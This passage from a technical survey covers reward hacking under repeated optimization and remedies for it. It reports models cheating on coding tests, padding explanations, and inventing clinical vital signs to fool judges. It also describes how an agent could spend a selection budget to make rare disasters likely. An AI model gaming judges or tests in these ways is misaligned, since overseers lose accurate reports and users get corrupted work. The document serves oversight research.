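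These results fit a prediction by Gao and colleagues, who expected repeated RLHF to reduce errors on unfamiliar outputs but not the losses from ordinary noise in the scores. The results also depend on the labellers being more accurate than the judge. In the simulation, the large reward model was right by definition. If human labellers missed the silent script, each new judge trained on their labels would miss it too, however many rounds of retraining there were.

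Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*, describe a further risk, which is that the language model influences what the next judge will reward by writing the answers that judge trains on. They split the correct training update into the usual part and a part that accounts for this influence. Standard iterated RLHF leaves out the second part, and they show that it can then fail in a way they call alignment collapse. Restarting the language model does not by itself remove this influence, because the judge still learns from the old model's answers.

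If the judge stays fixed, developers will find it hard to tell from the training run alone that something has gone wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with a checker that makes mistakes. Rewards can rise even as the checker accepts a growing share of wrong answers. The paper proves that even the complete training record, including the model's probabilities and gradients, cannot reveal these errors, because the same record is consistent with different sets of correct answers. To detect them, developers need outside evidence of which answers are correct, such as fresh labels or an independent test.

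Training hard against an accurate judge does no damage. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. After 150 steps of training against an exact reward, its average true score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87. When a weakened judge checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. A reward based only on final outcomes gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71.

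### What filtering out hacks leaves behind

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) found that training can make a model cheat more often even when the judge makes no mistakes and no output that cheats enters the training data.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case, so the only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong answer. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated 28% of the time. To collect honest solutions, they sampled ten per problem, removed the cheats and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the system prompt.

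The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in during training, cheating went down, as one would expect from training on honest work.

The filter had judged only the finished code, but the model also learned from the reasoning that came before it. In the honest examples, half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, about a third stated an intention to pass them, and a fifth noticed that one was wrong. Some considered a special case before deciding against it. Training on these examples without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests without being asked.

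The proposals came from a different base distribution than the one the developers meant to improve. Filtering for honest code moved the outputs partway back toward the intended distribution, but only along the dimension the filter could measure. The same thing could happen in the migration if the company collected commands from a model under pressure to finish overnight, kept the safe ones and trained its ordinary model on them.

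The researchers say that this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, and they confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Training on the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training. In every model, though, training without the system prompt left more cheating than training with it. A commenter on the post suspected that most of the increase would disappear if the researchers trained on the code alone, without the reasoning. One of the researchers agreed that the test would be valuable, but the team had not run it.

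## Limiting the total selection over an episode or a training run

To keep mild filters from adding up to strong optimization, a developer can limit the total selection first, then work out how strict each filter can be. Suppose the company allows 10 nats for its 100-step migration, instead of the 69.3 that top-half filters apply. Spread evenly, that is 0.1 nats per step. A filter that accepts the best fraction $q$ of proposals uses $\ln(1/q)$ nats, so the overseer has to accept at least the best $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of proposals at each step.

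### A budget for the whole episode

With this budget, no run becomes more than $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely, so a disaster that would otherwise happen in one run in a million happens in at most about 2% of runs. Each of the six shortcuts that together destroy the customer records becomes at most 1.105 times as likely, and all six occur together in fewer than two runs per million. In the example with the quiet commands, the log becomes useless in about 0.2% of runs, compared with 98% under top-half filters.

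The company pays for this in performance. With normally distributed scores, the average total rises by about 19 instead of 80. Other ways of using 10 nats do better or worse:

| Selection rule | Average total | Largest density ratio of a run | Proposals drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half at 14 steps, no filter elsewhere | 11 | 16,000 | 114 |
| Worst tenth rejected at every step | 19 | 22,000 | 110 |
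| Best of two at 51 steps, no filter elsewhere | 29 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 151 |
| One filter on complete runs | 41 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

No rule can gain more than about 45 points from 10 nats. The single filter on complete runs comes close to that limit, but it needs about 22,000 complete sandboxed migrations for each one it accepts. Best-of-two needs far less sampling for its gain, but it leaves almost no protection against rare disasters, as the third column shows.

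An even split also wastes some of the budget, because a filter changes nothing and uses nothing at a step where the model has only one sensible command to propose. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which keeps a language model close to a safer one to reduce copyright risk, describes a constant cap per step as often too conservative for this reason. Its method tracks how much divergence each step uses and carries the remainder forward, and the paper proves that the total still stays within the budget for any text up to the maximum length. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) applies a similar budget to training a coding model. The developer may reserve more of it for late turns or tool calls, as long as the schedule is fixed before anyone certifies the sequence. The paper warns that checking sampled runs doesn't establish the guarantee, which requires nearly every possible run to stay within budget.

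Carrying unused nats forward lets an agent use many of them at once. If the first 50 steps of the migration use nothing, 5.1 nats are available at step 51, enough for a filter that passes one command in 164. An agent that plans when to use its nats can do more harm, because KL divergence is an average. With 10 nats to use as it likes, it could raise a one-in-a-million disaster to about 76% of runs. Cohen and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when their teacher agents used most of their nats on the first few silent replies. Counting the largest log density ratio at each step against the budget, instead of the average, is therefore safer. The same 10 nats would then allow a disaster rate of only 2%.

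The overseer also needs to know its acceptance rate at every step, which it can't learn from a single proposal. An overseer who believes the rate is 90% when it is really 85% will apply 16 nats of selection over the run instead of 10.5. Estimating the rate to within about three percentage points takes around 100 extra proposals per step. Once the budget is used up, the overseer must either accept whatever the model proposes or halt the agent. It can still halt the agent to stop an obviously destructive command, because halting doesn't make any command more likely.

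In a training loop, the budget has to cover the total divergence from the original model. If each round keeps the top half of the samples and the model learns the filtered distribution exactly, the divergence reaches about 10 nats after 14 rounds. A real model may reach that point sooner because fitting errors add drift, so developers should measure the trained model's divergence directly and not just add up the amounts expected from each filter.

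### Aiming for a target

A budget limits the selection but not the resulting score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) constrain the score instead of the selection. They give the agent a target range for its expected total, which they call an aspiration, and the agent passes this target down from step to step.

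Suppose each of the 100 steps offers a plain command worth 0 points and a clever one worth 1, and the target is a total of 60. Before starting, the agent works backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from every state. It can choose either command at the first step. If it picks the clever one, it can still finish with any total from 1 to 100, including 60, and the target for the remaining 99 steps becomes 59. An agent that keeps picking clever commands reaches a target of 0 after 60 steps and must choose plain ones for the remaining 40. A top-half overseer with the same scores would keep accepting clever commands for all 100 steps.

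When the freely chosen action puts the target out of reach, the agent moves the target for that action to the nearest reachable value and finds a second action that misses the target in the other direction. It then chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the original target. For example, with a target of 0.3 at the last step, it picks the clever command 30% of the time.

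The environment may also respond unpredictably. Let $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest expected totals after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ the same for the state $s'$ that follows. A target $e$ keeps its relative position in the range:

$$e' = V_{\min}(s') + \frac{e - Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)}\,\big(V_{\max}(s') - V_{\min}(s')\big).$$

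If the target is an interval, the agent shifts it in the same way and shrinks it where it would extend beyond the new range. Shrinking matters for an agent that starts with the instruction "at least 60". The upper end of its interval is initially the maximum but may later drop below it, in which case the agent no longer accepts the highest total.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total ends up within the aspiration whenever some policy could achieve this. The guarantee covers only the expectation, because the method offsets gains from the agent's choices but not gains from luck. Suppose the network is fast half the time, which adds 10 points, and slow otherwise, which adds none. The remaining steps can add between 0 and 50 points either way. If the target is 30, the method subtracts the expected gain of 5 and aims for 25 from the remaining steps in both cases, so the run ends at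 35 or 25.

The method also handles several measures at once by replacing the interval with a region of acceptable combinations. For example, the developer could ask for at least a 95% chance of finishing overnight and at most a 0.1% chance of losing records. Such limits only work for harms that the developer can name and the model can predict, whereas the quantilizer's bound needs no description of the harm.

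The algorithm needs a complete model of the task with finitely many states, none of which the agent can revisit. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, so preparation is manageable for a small planning problem but infeasible for a live server. With a single measure, the developer also has to compute a maximizing policy during preparation to find the top of each range, even though the agent doesn't follow that policy.

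A modest target also does little to constrain how the agent reaches it. In the normal example, an average total of 40 requires at least 8 nats of selection, but the basic algorithm does not limit the agent to 8. The agent could reach 40 with strange commands that no engineer would write. Dima and colleagues suggest using the remaining freedom in choosing actions to improve safety, for instance by choosing at random among adequate actions or staying close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against maximizing any of these safety criteria, since that would bring back the problem they want to avoid.

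### An imitator that asks for help

Both remedies take the source of proposals as given. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent can stay within a few hundred bits of an ideal imitator and still act as no person would. They propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

The pessimistic imitator keeps a set $\mathcal{M}$ of plausible models of the person it imitates. A model belongs to the set if its current probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of all models at least as likely, itself included. After a history $h$, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it:

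$$\nu_\alpha(y \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} \nu(y \mid h).$$

When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to act with the remaining probability. For example, the careful engineers from the migration log take shortcuts 30% of the time, and the hasty ones 70% of the time. An imitator unsure which kind it is imitating takes a shortcut 30% of the time, takes a careful step 30% of the time, and asks the person to act the other 40%.

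The agent updates its beliefs only on actions that the engineer chose. This removes one source of drift, because the agent's own shortcuts in the log no longer count as evidence that the engineer is hasty.

If the true model of the person starts with prior probability $w$ and $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any agent within $b$ nats of the imitator is therefore within $b$ nats of the person, and it gives probability zero to any action the person would never take. Bounds on density ratios carry over too, so if a filter at most doubles the imitator's probability of an action, the filtered probability is at most twice the person's.

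Asking the engineer can still make some actions more likely, however. Suppose the engineer is careful and takes shortcuts 30% of the time. The imitator takes shortcuts on its own 30% of the time, and it asks the engineer 40% of the time, which adds another 12 percentage points ($0.4 \times 0.3$). Shortcuts then occur 42% of the time instead of 30%. In general, if $\theta$ is the chance of asking, an action can become up to $1 + \theta$ times as likely, much as with the unchecked second draw after a rejection. These factors multiply over a long run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bound the KL divergence over $t$ steps by a quantity that grows like $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step goes to zero even though the total may keep rising.

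They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, in the sense that the cubes of its asking probabilities have a finite expected sum. The bound on that sum is proportional to $\alpha^{-3}/w$, which can be enormous. In a toy example, an imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million candidate models of the human agent, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. If the models start out equally likely, the bound is about $10^{50}$, which is useless for a task of 32,768 steps. The imitator actually asked about 487 times, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

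Nobody knows how to build this for a language model. The exact method has to track every candidate model of the person, and these must include the true one. A small ensemble of networks might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. The developer also has to guess $w$ to set $\alpha$. Too large an $\alpha$ may exclude the true model, while a smaller one leads to more questions.

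An agent seems to need to ask for some help if it is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the chance of surviving a whole task as the product of the chances at each step. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that the rate of asking can fall to zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this second result to environments with infinitely many states where some mistakes are permanent.

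Even with a perfect pessimistic imitator, the effects of repeated filtering multiply. A hundred filters that each keep the top half of its proposals can make a run $2^{100}$ times likelier than it would be for the real engineer. A selection budget is therefore still needed, though the imitator makes that budget trustworthy.

### Correcting the score before training on it

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) try to correct the score without changing the amount of selection. They consider a developer who has a cheap AI judge, can afford only a handful of expert labels, and wants to know which outputs the experts should label. Labelling ordinary outputs of the base model tends to miss errors that matter only after training, because the base model rarely produces outputs that exploit the judge.

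Let $j$ be the judge's score and $h$ the true one. Training a base model $P_0$ against a score $f$ at strength $\beta$ ideally gives $P_f(y) \propto P_0(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)}$. The developer draws outputs from some distribution $\rho$ for labelling, uses the labels to produce a corrected score $r$, and trains on that. Compared with training on $h$ itself, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\max_{f,\,y}\frac{P_f(y)}{\rho(y)}\right)\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r),$$

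where $f$ ranges over all scores close to $j$, and the loss counts the KL penalty as well as the true score. The bracket is again a largest density ratio. It is large if training could make some output common that the experts had almost no chance of seeing.

The envelope distribution makes this ratio as small as possible. It gives each output the highest probability that training on any nearby score could give it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. To sample from it, the developer trains a copy of the model on the uncorrected judge, draws outputs from the copy, and keeps each with a probability that is higher for outputs to which the copy assigns low probability. The developer never deploys the copy, and uses it only to show the experts what optimization against the judge would produce.

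The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for recorded vital signs, including invented ones. In one transcript the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other made-up readings. The judge gave it full marks.

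The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, in place of the expert physician. It labeled eight notes for each selection method, and a second OpenAI model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions to fix the disagreements. The researchers then trained the note-writer on the new scores and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs: base labels | Envelope labels | Quality: base labels | Envelope labels |
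|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The two judges looked equally good after 32 updates and differed only after further training. The envelope labels led to instructions that gave the lowest score for any invented number, while the base labels led to smaller deductions. The 95% interval for the final difference in quality is 0.049 to 0.150. But the envelope-trained model was hardly better than the untrained one, so its advantage comes mostly from avoiding damage.

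In a second experiment, the judge favoured answers that agreed with a user's mistaken belief. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before training and would have done so 37.7% of the time after ideal training on that judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers reduced the error rate only to 33.5%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

The mathematics holds only if the true score lies within a known distance of the judge's, which developers usually can't check. The rejection method can also require many draws. In one simulation, it would have needed about 13 million for each output it kept, although the target in the clinical experiment was to keep 80% of draws. The method can reveal only errors that show up in what the experts read. To catch the six shortcuts, the experts would have to label complete migrations, because no single command looks wrong.

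### Restarting the model or renewing the overseer

The four remedies address different kinds of repetition, so a developer could reasonably combine them.

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Main cost | Repetition it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode budget | Acceptance rates and a safe total | Most of the gain in score | Reviews, steps or training rounds, if counted from the original model |
| Aspiration | A full model of the task and a sensible target | Any benefit beyond the target | Gains that pile up over steps |
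| Pessimistic imitator | Candidate models that include the real person | Human time, and no known way to build it | Steps that shape later proposals |
| Envelope sampling | Trusted labels and the rough size of the judge's errors | An extra training run | Repeated training on one flawed score |

The quantilal policy's limit on visits to states is another way to fix a total, for developers who can list the states that matter.

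Developers can do some of this more simply by restarting from the original model. If every round of reinforcement learning does so, as in the most robust setup that Wolf and colleagues tried, a limit on one round also limits the whole series, and developers don't need to track a cumulative total. Restarting gives up whatever continued training might have added. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, restarting has the same effect only if the samples are also drawn fresh from the original model, and mixing in enough original data can substitute for restarting.

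For an agent in the middle of a task, the nearest equivalent is clearing its log. This stops earlier shortcuts from shaping new proposals, but it doesn't undo their effects, such as a backup left on the wrong server.

Renewing the overseer can replace envelope sampling in many cases. Developers who collect fresh labels on the latest model's outputs already show the experts what optimization produces. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this by labelling outputs directly from the copy trained on the flawed judge. After 64 updates in the clinical task, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 with envelope labels and 29 with base labels. The envelope's extra weight on rare outputs helped in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The trained copy produced almost only the most overrated one, so labelling its outputs left the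 judge's other three errors uncorrected.

A retrained judge is still reliable only near the outputs that people have labelled. In every round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the judge's scores diverged from the true scores once the model had moved far enough from the labelled answers. Developers who retrain the judge therefore still need to limit how far the model moves before they collect new labels.
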